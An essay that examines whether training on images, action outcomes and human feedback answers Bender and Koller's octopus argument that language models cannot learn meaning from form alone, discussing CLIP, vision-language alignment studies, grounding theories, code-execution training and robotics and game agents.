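# Do images, action and interaction answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument?

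## What does the octopus argument require of a learner?

The octopus argument is a thought experiment about whether a machine can learn what language means from text alone. Bender and Koller (2020) used it in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) to support their claim that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They had in mind language models such as BERT and GPT-2, which learn by predicting words in text. Researchers and newspapers had begun to say that these models "understand" English.

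Most leading AI models now train on images, the results of actions and people's judgements of their answers, as well as on text. To answer the octopus argument, this additional training would have to give a learner two things that are easy to confuse: a link between words and the world, and a grasp of what a speaker is trying to achieve.

### The story

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea telegraph cable, which an octopus taps into. The octopus is extremely intelligent and very good at spotting statistical patterns, but it starts with no English and can never see the islands. After listening for a long time, it predicts B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

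The octopus may be able to pass as B while A only wants small talk, because chat about the day mostly serves to keep people company, and coherent text is enough for that. Bender and Koller therefore grant at this first stage that a learner can become fluent without any access to the world.

Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks B for experiences and improvements. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it cannot build one. But it has noticed that B tends to answer similarly worded messages with praise, so it does the same. A may well be satisfied. The example is meant to show that A supplies the reply's meaning. People who write English normally mean something by it, so A assumes that this correspondent does too.

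Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. A helpful reply now has to fit real objects in a situation that A and B have never discussed, so praise is not enough. Bender and Koller write that the octopus would fail at this point if the bear had not eaten A before she could notice the deception. They attribute the failure to the octopus having no means of "hypothesizing and testing the underlying communicative intents".

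### Form, standing meaning and communicative intent

Form is any observable realisation of language: marks on a page, the bytes of a text, the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. Communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, such as to inform, to request or simply to socialise. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the two:

M ⊆ E × I

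E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and E × I is the set of all possible pairings of an expression with an intent. M is the subset of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to evoke i. On this definition, understanding means recovering i from e.

Speakers and listeners make that trip by way of standing meaning, which is what an expression contributes in every context of use. Each language supplies a second relation,

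C ⊆ E × S

whose pairs (e, s) match expressions with their standing meanings. Linguists disagree about what standing meanings are, and Bender and Koller take no side. They assume only that a standing meaning has an interpretation, for instance a way of checking a sentence for truth against a model of the world. That assumption matters, because it means that C leads outside language just as M does.

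One of Bender and Koller's examples is "Open the window!" The form e is a string of sixteen characters. C pairs it with an s that is roughly a directive for the person addressed to open a certain window, which the context picks out. This s is the same whoever utters the sentence. If a cook shouts it in a kitchen full of smoke, the intent i is to get whoever stands nearest the window to let the smoke out at once. If a teacher writes it on the board as an example of the imperative, a pupil who gets up and opens a window has recovered s but missed i. M contains both pairs of e and i, and nothing in the sixteen characters distinguishes the two intents. The listener gets from e to s by knowing English, and from s to i by using what they know of the situation and of the speaker's state of mind.

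A learner can make progress on one of the two steps without making progress on the other. It might connect "window" with windows but have no idea why anyone would mention one, or it might sense that the cook urgently wants something done but not know what a window is. The link between words and the world belongs mainly to C, and the speaker's purpose belongs mainly to M.

### The argument and its scope

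Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Meaning connects form with something outside language: with intents in the case of M, with interpretable standing meanings in the case of C.
2. A learner can acquire such a connection only if its training data carry some signal about the non-linguistic end of it.
3. A language model, which Bender and Koller define as any system trained only to predict strings, receives form and no such signal.
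4. So a language model can learn neither M nor C.

Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. More text would not prevent this, because people constantly form new intents about changing circumstances, and an octopus that relied on memory would need infinitely many pairs of message and reply.

Step 1 is a working definition and step 3 describes a training method. The argument depends mostly on step 2, and the serious objections are to that step.

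Step 3 limits the conclusion to models that only predict strings, so it does not cover a model that learns from captioned photographs or from the outcomes of a robot's movements. Extra labels on text can also be enough, as Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on reading-comprehension data because those data specify how one piece of text bears on another. They do not exempt every system trained on pictures, since they expect a learner to fail as well if its photographs have no connection with its text.

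Bender and Koller also concede that adding grounding data, which connect language to something outside it, could conceivably let a system learn meaning "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". The argument therefore no longer applies to a model once its training includes suitable images or actions, but how much meaning the model can then learn depends on how much those data reveal about what speakers intended. The paper's examples range from photographs and sounds to dialogues annotated with signs of success or failure, such as the listener's gaze, a signal Koller had studied himself.

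### What each kind of experience might add

They cite Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) with approval for a fuller account of what a learner gains from each addition. *Experience Grounds Language* sorts training settings into five "World Scopes", from lowest to highest: a curated collection of text, the text of the whole internet, perception, embodiment (acting in a world) and social life.

Bisk and colleagues use one test question to illustrate all but the highest of their levels: is an orange more like a baseball or more like a banana? A learner with a small corpus may find only that all three words name things one can hold. A learner with internet text may also find that oranges and baseballs roll. One with images and video can notice how readily each object deforms, but is likely to misjudge the force required. One that has handled the objects knows that the orange and the baseball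 have similar weight and texture, while the orange and the banana both have peel and can be eaten. For the highest level, Bisk and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which someone has written "BULL" on a fence around a field. The reader has to infer that the word is a warning and that the bull is on the other side.

They set a strict condition for each rung. A learner has not reached perception if it could succeed at its task without perceiving anything. It has not reached embodiment if somebody could list all its possible actions and their consequences, as is possible in many simulators. It reaches the social rung only if its goals require it to cooperate with a human, so a chatbot that discusses social life at length may still not have reached that rung.

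The middle rungs mostly help a learner connect words to the world, and the top one helps it grasp a speaker's purpose. Unlike steps 1 to 4, which are all or nothing, the ladder is a matter of degree. Bisk and colleagues accept that text teaches a good deal about how words and sentences relate to one another, which Bender and Koller would call a reflection of meaning. Current models easily answer the sample questions about oranges and baseballs, so the ladder now works better as a list of what training supplies than as a prediction of what models will get wrong.

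Social life comes last on the ladder, but children seem to depend on it from the start. Bender and Koller cite an experiment by the psychologist Patricia Kuhl and her colleagues. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* summarises its design. Infants from English-speaking homes had twelve sessions of Mandarin between nine and ten months of age. Those who met the speakers in person could afterwards tell apart Mandarin speech sounds that infants of that age normally stop distinguishing. Infants who got the same sessions on video or as sound alone could not. An older case in *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* also supports this. Deaf parents tried to teach their hearing children spoken English through television, without success.

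The video supplied sight and sound, so perception without company was not enough for these infants. The experiment shows that company helps infants even in learning to distinguish sounds. Those distinctions are form, so the experiment bears only indirectly on meaning. Infants also don't always need company to learn from what they see and hear. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* also lists studies in which infants regained sensitivity to unfamiliar kinds of faces from videos, and to foreign musical rhythms from a CD.

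Dare Baldwin's work on word learning is more relevant. Children of 18 to 20 months encountered a new object and heard a new word. *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition* describes two conditions. In one, the adult who said the word was attending to the object together with the child. In the other, the child could hear but not see the adult, and thought the adult was on the phone. Children appeared to learn the word only in the first condition, although both conditions paired the word with the object. The hidden speaker gave the child no reason to think that the word was about the object.

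The first condition is a case of joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, joint attention differs from parallel looking because a look, a smile or a sound acknowledges the sharing. The child studies add this to perception. A child who sees several things can use joint attention to learn which of them the speaker is talking about, which is evidence about i.

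Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. Toddlers whose caregivers name whatever the child is already looking at have larger vocabularies, but the systematic review *Do the Eyes Have It?* cautions that studies linking joint attention to vocabulary are mainly correlational. Some psychologists also explain much of word learning by plain association. Bender and Koller's conclusion that machines should not be expected to manage without what children need is also only loosely supported, because studies of how infants learn from their experience cannot show what is possible for a very different learner with vastly more text.

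### Three ways to answer it

People who claim to have answered the octopus argument may have done any of three things. They may have built a system outside the argument's scope, which is easy and shows nothing about what the system learned. They may have met the argument's requirement, with data that reveal speakers' intents and a model that learns from those data. Or they may have shown that the requirement is mistaken.

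Julian Michael, a researcher in natural language processing, develops the best-known case against the requirement. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, observes that "it is not in the data" does not entail "nobody can learn it". Statisticians recover unobserved variables all the time. A hidden Markov model, for example, explains a visible sequence by a hidden one, and fitting it can recover the hidden states from the visible data, so that only their labels remain to be learned. (He admits that this works because the statistician has assumed the right kind of model in advance.)

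Michael's version for the octopus concerns colour. Suppose that the octopus has worked out from text where every colour word falls between light and dark, warm and cool, saturated and washed out, without knowing what any of those six words refers to. It comes ashore, and A shows it examples of each. It can now use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown it lavender. Michael argues that it learned the word partly from text, while still under water. Bender granted something close to this in the online chat of the 2020 conference, where she wrote that a learner with a "toe hold" outside language could in principle use the structure of language to get a long way. Step 2 then holds only in a reduced form, in which the learner needs some outside signal, but perhaps very little.

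Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, doubts that even this much is certain. Astronomers first predicted the motions of lights in the sky without knowing the mechanism, and a preference for simple theories helped them towards the right one. The octopus might likewise settle on the simplest world that explains the messages, and so could learn the structure of the world above the water. It is less clear how a preference for simplicity would help it work out which actual things the word "coconut" refers to.

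An objection from the opposite direction is that the requirement is the wrong one. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, complains that proposals for grounding keep adding images or video but leave the way of learning much the same. He argues that language rests on public standards of correct use, which speakers accept as binding but also dispute and renegotiate. A learner would have to take part in this practice, and no number of images could replace that.

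### The bear question today

In 2019 Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 A's plea for help with the bear. One reply was "You're not going to get away with this!" Another advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and Bender and Koller suggested that no pure language model could do this sum.

Later models soon succeeded at both tasks. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the prompts on GPT-3, a larger model also trained on text alone. It got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about the bear. Current models do both without coaxing. The forecast about arithmetic was wrong, and Guerzhoy attributes the error to neglect of learners' built-in biases, which can lead them to model the world that produced the data.

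The bear example is harder to score. GPT-3 may have recalled published advice on bears. Michael also reads the octopus test as an illustration of what B has and the octopus lacks, not as a diagnostic, and takes the thesis to imply only that some test would expose a learner trained on form alone. Bender likewise wrote in the conference chat that whether the octopus could fool A was not really the point. Koller, however, kept the behavioural claim, writing that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" the learner. Because exposure need only come "eventually", no finite run of good answers can refute this claim, and for the same reason GPT-2's bad answers did little to support it.

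Today's models provide little evidence for either side, because their training has included photographs, the outcomes of actions and people's ratings of their answers. When such a model gives sound advice about a bear and some sticks, a defender of step 2 can attribute the advice to this extra training, while a critic can attribute it to the text.

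## Does training on images connect words to the world, or only add more form?

Bender and Koller follow the octopus with a second thought experiment, in which a language model learns from English text and also gets a very large collection of photographs. It may train on the photographs in any way that involves only images, but nothing connects the photographs to the text. Then someone shows it a picture and asks, "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Or they tell it that Kim saw the picture and said "What a cute dog!", and ask what is cute.

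Bender and Koller expect the model to fail. It may have learned to group pictures of dogs together, and it may have learned how English speakers use the word "dog", but it has no evidence that the word belongs with that group of pictures. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, get this evidence from training on pictures paired with text.

### How training supplies the pairing

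One method is contrastive training, which OpenAI used for its 2021 model CLIP. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. At every training step CLIP receives a batch of N pictures with their N captions. Write s_ij for the (scaled) similarity between the vector of picture i and the vector of caption j. Training then raises, for each picture i, the quantity

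p_i = exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij)

which is the probability that CLIP assigns to the picture's own caption, out of all the captions in the batch. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all the pictures. The N true pairs move closer together and the N² − N false ones move apart, until a photograph of a leaping dog lies near the words "a dog jumping".

In training, CLIP only has to tell the right caption from the others in the batch. A batch rarely contains two captions that differ only in the number of dogs, so this training does little to teach the model to count.

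A second method attaches an image encoder to an already trained language model. The encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, and a small network converts these into the format of the language model's word vectors. The language model then predicts a caption or an answer with those vectors in its context. The LLaVA models, for example, add an encoder to the text models Vicuna or Mistral.

This second kind of training still consists of predicting strings, like the kind that Bender and Koller ruled out, but whether the next word should be "two" or "three" depends on how many dogs are in the photograph. The model therefore gets a signal about something outside language, which the octopus never had.

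### What a caption reveals about its writer

Suppose the training data include a photograph of a spaniel captioned "What a cute dog!" A learner can work out from many such pairs which animals the word "dog" applies to. That is progress on C, the relation between expressions and their standing meanings. The learner can also answer the question about Kim, because the spaniel is the only thing in the picture that the word fits.

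A model trained on pairs of images and captions learns much less about the writer's intent. The writer may have wanted to please a friend who had just bought the dog, or to sell a litter of puppies, and the caption and photograph could be the same in both cases. The replies under the post, or the rest of the writer's account, might show which it was, but the training pair doesn't include them.

Captions carry some evidence of their writers' purposes. A photograph of a car with the words "one careful owner" usually comes from someone who wants to sell the car, and a model can learn that pattern. Bender and Koller's concession about added data therefore applies to captions, but to a limited extent, because most captions reveal only a few common purposes.

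Contrastive training also differs from the way children learn. The toddlers in Baldwin's experiments apparently learned a new word for an object only when the speaker was attending to that object. Contrastive training does not check what the caption's writer was attending to. If a website regularly put the wrong captions under its photographs, CLIP would learn the wrong pairs just as readily. It benefits because people usually choose captions to fit their pictures, but it does not have to work out that they did.

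### Is a photograph more form?

Some philosophers deny that pictures connect a machine's words to the world. Searle (1980) gives the classic argument in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He imagines himself locked in a room, following English instructions for answering Chinese messages with Chinese characters. His answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

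One response, which Searle calls the robot reply, is to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. Searle answers by putting himself back in the room, now inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this, so the camera only gives him more symbols to manipulate.

Defenders of the octopus argument cannot easily use this answer, because if Searle is right, no training data could give a program understanding. Bender and Koller argue only about what a learner can get from its evidence, and they allow that suitable data might give it understanding. Searle also remarks that the robot reply adds causal relations with the outside world. So he accepts that a camera connects the machine to the world in one sense, but denies that this connection amounts to understanding.

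Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) direct a version of the case at current models in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems by the maps between their parts, to draw two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. On the human route, the person consults human-authored content, labelled C, and interprets it. On the other, the person prompts a trained model and interprets its output. The diagram also includes an arrow labelled "experience" that runs directly from people to the world, W, but no such arrow from the model.

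Floridi and colleagues hold that pictures do not connect words to the world. A picture of a coffee cup, they write, is "a representation created by human agents using some devices", so image data enrich a model's content without narrowing the gap between that content and the world. They say much the same of robots, which process sensor data.

The mathematics does not settle the question, because Floridi and colleagues assume the missing arrow when they set up the diagram. The answer depends on whether C includes photographs. They initially define C as well-formed and meaningful text, which excludes them. They could widen C to include everything that people record, but then learning only from C would no longer mean learning only from language. They also object that a digital image lacks the continuous, dynamic character of human perception. That is true, but Bender and Koller's requirement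 concerns training signals, not experience.

Bender and Koller define form as realisations of language, so a photograph of a page or a street sign contains form, but a photograph of a dog generally does not. Light reflected from the dog determined the pixels, and would have done so even if nobody had ever had a word for dogs. People choose what to photograph, and their choices shape the data, but those choices are not language. Bender and Koller also specify in their second thought experiment that the pictures are unconnected with the text, which they would have had no reason to do if they thought of photographs as more form.

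Bender (2023) supports the same conclusion with a thought experiment in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*. She asks her audience to imagine being in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time but nobody to talk to, and asks whether they could learn Thai. She has removed every document that contains images or text in another language. They could look for short sequences that recur everywhere and guess that these have grammatical functions. To work out meaning, they might look for a book that is obviously a translation of one they know well. An illustrated encyclopedia would have helped, but she has removed it. Bender concludes that only strategies that bring in outside information work.

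Bender removes the illustrated books because pictures would be outside information. She has not since extended the argument to models that learn from pictures, and Bender (2025) still describes it as an argument about systems whose only input is form.

The translated book is a more awkward example for Bender's side. Nobody gives the reader a list of Thai words with their English equivalents, so the reader has to match patterns in the Thai text to a story they already know. A model trained on millions of photographs also has something to match its text to, even if its training never paired words with pictures.

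### How much of the structure of vision is already in text

Text can be aligned with pictures only if the two have a similar structure. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, tested for this similarity using fourteen language models trained on text, from the BERT, GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2 families, and fourteen vision models. They left CLIP out of the main results because it was trained on both text and images.

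For each concept, such as a kind of animal or tool, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many photographs of it. They also averaged a language model's vectors for its name across sentences from Wikipedia. With 70 per cent of the concepts they then fitted a matrix Ω that carries the picture vectors A as close as possible to the word vectors B:

minimise ‖ΩA − B‖, where Ω must be orthogonal

An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect a set of points but cannot stretch or bend it, so the distances between the points stay the same. Suppose Li and colleagues fit such a matrix, Ω, on apples and bananas, and it then maps pictures of lemons close to the word "lemon". This can happen only if lemons stand in similar relations to the other fruit in both the image vectors and the word vectors.

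They tested Ω on the remaining 30 per cent of concepts, with 79,059 words to choose from. In the best combinations, a correct name was among the 100 nearest words for about 64 per cent of the concepts. Picking at random would achieve 0.15 per cent, and a baseline that used only word length and frequency achieved 0.6 per cent. Larger language models did better than smaller ones in the same family.

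The match is coarse. When Li and colleagues narrowed the search to the ten nearest words, they found the right word for at most about one concept in five. For pictures of a royal palm, the nearest words included "royal palm" but also "palais" and "palatines", which resemble "palm" only in spelling. Of the three families of vision model, ResNet models, which had learned to sort photographs into categories that people had named, did best. Models that learned only by filling in missing parts of images did worst. Some of the similarity between pictures and text may therefore come from human labels.

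A more basic objection is that Li and colleagues needed thousands of paired examples to fit Ω, and Bender and Koller's second thought experiment includes no such pairs. The result supports Michael's view of the octopus that comes ashore, which is that a learner with the structure of language needs only some examples to connect the rest, but it does not show that a learner could do this without any examples.

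Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to do without pairs altogether. Their method uses only the similarities within each set. In pictures as in text, a cat is more like a dog than like an aeroplane. Let X_ij be the similarity between the pictures of classes i and j, and Y_ij the similarity between names i and j, with the names in an unknown order. The task is to find the reordering π of the names that makes the two tables agree best:

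minimise Σ_ij l(X_ij, Y_π(i)π(j))

where l measures how far two entries differ. With ten classes there are 3,628,800 possible orders, few enough for a computer to check them all. Chance would put one name in ten in the right place. Most of the vision models did better than that. The best was DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and its matches reached 80 per cent on one set of ten classes and 100 per cent on another.

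In that experiment, the researchers had already sorted the photographs by class. In a harder version, they used an algorithm to sort unlabelled photographs into clusters, then matched the clusters to the ten names. With the best combination, 51.1 per cent of the photographs received the right name, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance.

This comes close to Bender and Koller's unpaired photographs, and it shows that a system can sometimes connect words with pictures that nobody has paired. But Schnaus and colleagues set a much easier task than the thought experiment does. They supplied ten names and knew that each had a matching group of pictures, whereas a learner with a whole language and a whole photograph collection would not know which words have pictures. For larger sets, they used the true pairing to pick classes that were likely to match well, and accuracy still fell as the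 sets grew. CLIP, which had learned from paired images and text, did best at most sizes. They also think the method is highly unlikely to work for a phrase such as "freedom of speech", which has no obvious counterpart in pictures. Matching the right name to a group of dog pictures also does not enable a system to say how many of the dogs are jumping.

The result weakens Bender and Koller's claim about unpaired photographs more than it weakens their octopus argument. Photographs carry information about the world even without captions, so a learner that has them is not confined to form. The octopus has no photographs. Blind matching suggests that if it came ashore, it might connect some of its words to things by looking around, without A pointing at anything, but it does not show that the octopus knew what a coconut was while still under water.

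### What images change in practice

If text already holds much of the structure of vision, adding pictures may improve a model's knowledge of the visible world less than expected. To test this, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, compared vision-language models with the text models they were built on. They used 1,400 multiple-choice questions written in words alone, so that both kinds of model could answer. One question was whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, and another was whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than the hips when the hands are behind the back. About 70 per cent of the questions concerned vision, and the rest concerned hearing, touch, taste and smell.

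| Text model | Correct | Vision-language model built on it | Correct | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.64% | 3.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.64% | 2.68 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.00% | 1.64 |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.32% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.89% | 1.57 |

The average gain was 2.32 points, and some of it may have come from the vision-language models' extra training in following instructions rather than from pictures. The larger Qwen2 text model beat the smaller Qwen2 vision-language model by more than eleven points, so a bigger text model helped far more than pictures did. People scored 86 per cent and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.04 per cent, but that model dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to what current models can do. The comparisons within each pair of models are more informative.

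In a second test, Yang and colleagues checked whether a model's vector for a sensory word was closer to that of a synonym than to that of an opposite, for instance whether "small" was closer to "little" than to "big". The text-only model BERT scored best overall, at 72.21 per cent. CLIP scored best on visual words, at 75.37 per cent against BERT's 70.44, but trailed BERT by almost ten points on words for the other senses. This fits the idea that contrastive training on pictures mainly helps with visual words, but CLIP and BERT differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

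Neither test measures the ability that Bender and Koller asked about. Yang and colleagues removed the pictures so that text models could take the test too, so they measured what a model had retained from the pictures it was trained on. A text model cannot count the jumping dogs in a photograph, because it cannot take the photograph as input. A vision-language model can take it as input, and training on paired images and text gives the model a chance of counting correctly. So the small gains in the table are compatible with a large gain in connecting words to what is in view.

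Experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025), which Floridi and colleagues discuss, give direct evidence of that connection. When a scene matched a word, the models gave the word a higher probability, and the increase was larger than co-occurrence in text would predict. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to particular components in the middle layers that gather information from the scene and pass it to where the model predicts the word. When they disabled some of these components, the effect shrank. Floridi and colleagues reply that the model has only linked one set of representations to another. Even so, the scene affects which word the model predicts, and the octopus had no such link. Whether this link amounts to reference is a further question, since Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes referential grounding from sensorimotor grounding.

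Earlier models also had clear gaps in what they learned from pictures. Floridi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jones, Bergen and Trott, who found that models trained on images and text responded to some pictorial features but differed from people on others, including the orientation of objects and their affordances, meaning what people can do with them. A photograph of a rope, for example, shows its colour and thickness but seldom how much weight it will hold.

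## Does learning from the results of actions supply what images lack?

When a learner acts, the result depends on the world and can expose a mistake. Someone who hangs from a rope, for example, finds out whether it will hold their weight. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have tried to work out when training on such results would connect a model's words to things.

### What makes a vector about something

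The 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* asks how a language model's vector for "coconut" could be about coconuts independently of how people interpret the model's output. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this property referential grounding. They argue that linking the vector to one for a picture of a coconut, which they call sensorimotor grounding, is not enough, because it connects two representations without explaining how either is about actual coconuts.

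They take two conditions for referential grounding from philosophical theories of how brain states come to represent things.

The first is a causal link that carries information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Similarly, an edge in view activates certain neurons in the visual cortex. The system must also use the information, as the brain does when later stages of vision build on those neurons' signals to detect food.

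The second condition is a history that gave the state its function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping it. Functions make errors possible. When an optical illusion activates an edge neuron, the neuron misrepresents the scene. Smoke from a theatre's smoke machine, by contrast, misrepresents nothing, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire. Training gives functions to an AI model's internal states as evolution gives them to organs, by keeping the states that help the model succeed.

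On this account, a model's past matters as well as its behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to equal those of a trained one. The two would give the same answers, but the untrained model's states would not be about anything, because no training had given them a function.

Models trained on text meet the first condition indirectly. People who had handled coconuts wrote about them, and the models learned from what they wrote. Most people can likewise talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near any. The second condition is harder to meet, because text alone determines whether a model has predicted the next word correctly.

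### One command, three systems

If someone says, "Bring me the coconut," CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, can at most pick the photograph that best fits the words. Its training adjusted both its image and text networks, but only a wrong match counted as an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore credit CLIP with limited sensorimotor grounding but doubt that it has referential grounding.

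That verdict is open to question. If CLIP has states that respond to coconuts, training presumably kept them because captions that mention coconuts tend to come with pictures of coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar explanation for Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves from written records of Othello games. Researchers found that it tracked whether each square was empty, its own or its opponent's. When they changed one disc from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predicted moves changed to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that predicting text can, in limited domains, give internal states the function of tracking something beyond text. They stress that games have strict rules. Captions don't, but this looks like a difference of degree.

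Google's SayCan (2022) can carry out the command. A language model breaks it into steps, such as finding the coconut, picking it up and carrying it to the table, and a separate control system moves the robot. But nobody trained the language model on the results of the robot's attempts. If the robot dropped every coconut, the model's vector for "coconut" would not change. The robot's body therefore adds nothing to the language model's referential grounding.

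In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements (a "vision-language-action model"). The further training changes the same network that processes the word "coconut". If an internal state helps the network steer the gripper to the coconut, training tends to strengthen that state. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it plausible that such states acquire new functions, tied to success in handling objects.

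SayCan and RT-2 both have bodies, so on this account a body is not sufficient for referential grounding. The difference is that only RT-2's training on robot control changed the part of the system that handles words.

### Grounding without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière also hold that neither pictures nor a body is necessary. They argue from preference tuning, in which developers train a model further on people's judgements of which of its answers is better. Suppose a model gives two answers when asked whether coconuts float, and the judges have to prefer the more accurate one. They choose "yes", which is more accurate because coconuts do float, and training makes that answer more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that this training selects internal states because they help the model produce true statements about the world, as the second condition requires. The model may still make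 false statements, just as a diseased heart may pump badly without losing its function.

However, the facts affect this training only through the judges' beliefs. If the judges all believed that coconuts sink, training would favour the wrong answer just as strongly. The model's states may therefore acquire only the function of matching what the judges believe. Learning from the results of actions has an advantage here, because a dropped coconut falls regardless of what anyone believes.

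Grindrod, another philosopher, objected in 2024 that models already do impressive things before preference tuning, so it would be odd if this "relatively marginal procedure" made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are separate, because quite simple organisms have internal states that are about things, and a complex system could produce impressive output that means nothing in itself.

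*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), a response to an earlier version of the argument, asks whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account they could, since the lucky model does everything its trained twin does. So a lack of referential grounding would not explain why the octopus fails to help with the bear, and behavioural tests alone cannot show that a model has such grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière also set aside whether models understand language or grasp what speakers intend. Even if they are right, preference tuning supplies only referential grounding, which is one of the two things the octopus lacks.

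### Running code as action

Programs offer a cleaner test than coconuts, because a computer can record exactly what a program does. In 2020, Bender and Koller imagined a model trained only on Java source code and argued that it could not learn what the programs do when they run. They granted that unit tests would give the model partial grounding. A unit test is a short check that a piece of code behaves as it should, such as that a function called "double" returns 4 when given 2.

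Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, supplied evidence of this kind on a large scale. The team trained its Code World Model partly on records of running Python programs, including more than 120 million functions. Each record gives the values of the program's variables before a line runs, then the line, then the values afterwards. One of the team's examples is a function that sets y equal to a and then, for each i from 0 to b − 1, adds y × i to y. With a = 1 and b = 3, y becomes

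1 + 1 × 0 = 1, then 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, then 2 + 2 × 2 = 6.

Source code alone gives a model the instruction to add y × i, but not the resulting values 1, 2 and 6.

To measure the effect, the team trained four versions of a smaller model, adding one kind of data at a time. Each version had to predict a function's output from its input, predict an input from the output, and repair real bugs.

| Data added | Outputs predicted | Inputs predicted | Bugs repaired |
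|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Code changes proposed on GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus records of running programs | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus sessions of an AI agent at work | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Training on records of running programs raised the model's accuracy at predicting output by 29 points, which is strong evidence that a model can learn what programs do from their results. The records did not help it repair bugs, but bug repair improved when the team added three million sessions in which an AI agent edited code, ran commands and received the computer's responses.

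The first version predicted 45 per cent of outputs without any of these records. Ordinary training data for code contain unit tests, comments and tutorials, which Bender and Koller's imagined model lacks, so this result does not refute the Java argument.

In a later stage, the full-size model learned from its own attempts at programming problems. A computer ran each solution, which received a reward of 1 if it passed every test and −1 if it failed. Training then made successful attempts more likely. This meets Bender and Koller's condition and goes beyond it, because the model's own program produces the result.

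Python is a favourable case, though, because its expressions mostly stand for things that a text file can contain, such as numbers and strings, rather than physical objects such as coconuts.

### What robots and game agents have learned

Google DeepMind's SIMA Team write in *SIMA 2* (2025) that RT-2 and similar models can handle objects and scenes that were new to them. A later model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, learned from the data of several kinds of robot (Gemini Robotics Team, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, 2025). Google DeepMind's web page *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists its progress scores as 0.83 on tasks like those in its training, 0.81 when things looked different, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when the robot needed new movements. New instructions and changes in appearance lowered its score much less than new movements did. This is what one would expect if the model learned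 words and how to recognize objects largely from text and images, and learned movements from robot data.

Its successors handle objects much better. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026 after testing it on more than 200 tasks. The Chinese outlet 智东西 reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that the model closed a toolbox lid in 93 per cent of attempts, while the earlier model always failed. Its success rate at moving a hanging mug to a table rose from 29 to 75 per cent, and it reached 96 per cent on a Mercedes production line. These gains probably come more from dexterity than from vocabulary. A robot can fail to close a lid because it pushes in the wrong place, even if its model has connected the word "lid" with lids.

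The same caution applies to SIMA 2, an agent that plays three-dimensional video games from the screen image, with a virtual keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team built it on Gemini Flash-Lite, which had already trained on text and images. Without training on games, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2 per cent of the tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7 per cent. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. In Minecraft, which the team had kept out of its training, SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 completed two. People new to Minecraft succeeded on only about 19 per cent of their first attempts at a sample of these tasks, although they surely understood words such as "spider", so low scores can reflect trouble with the controls.

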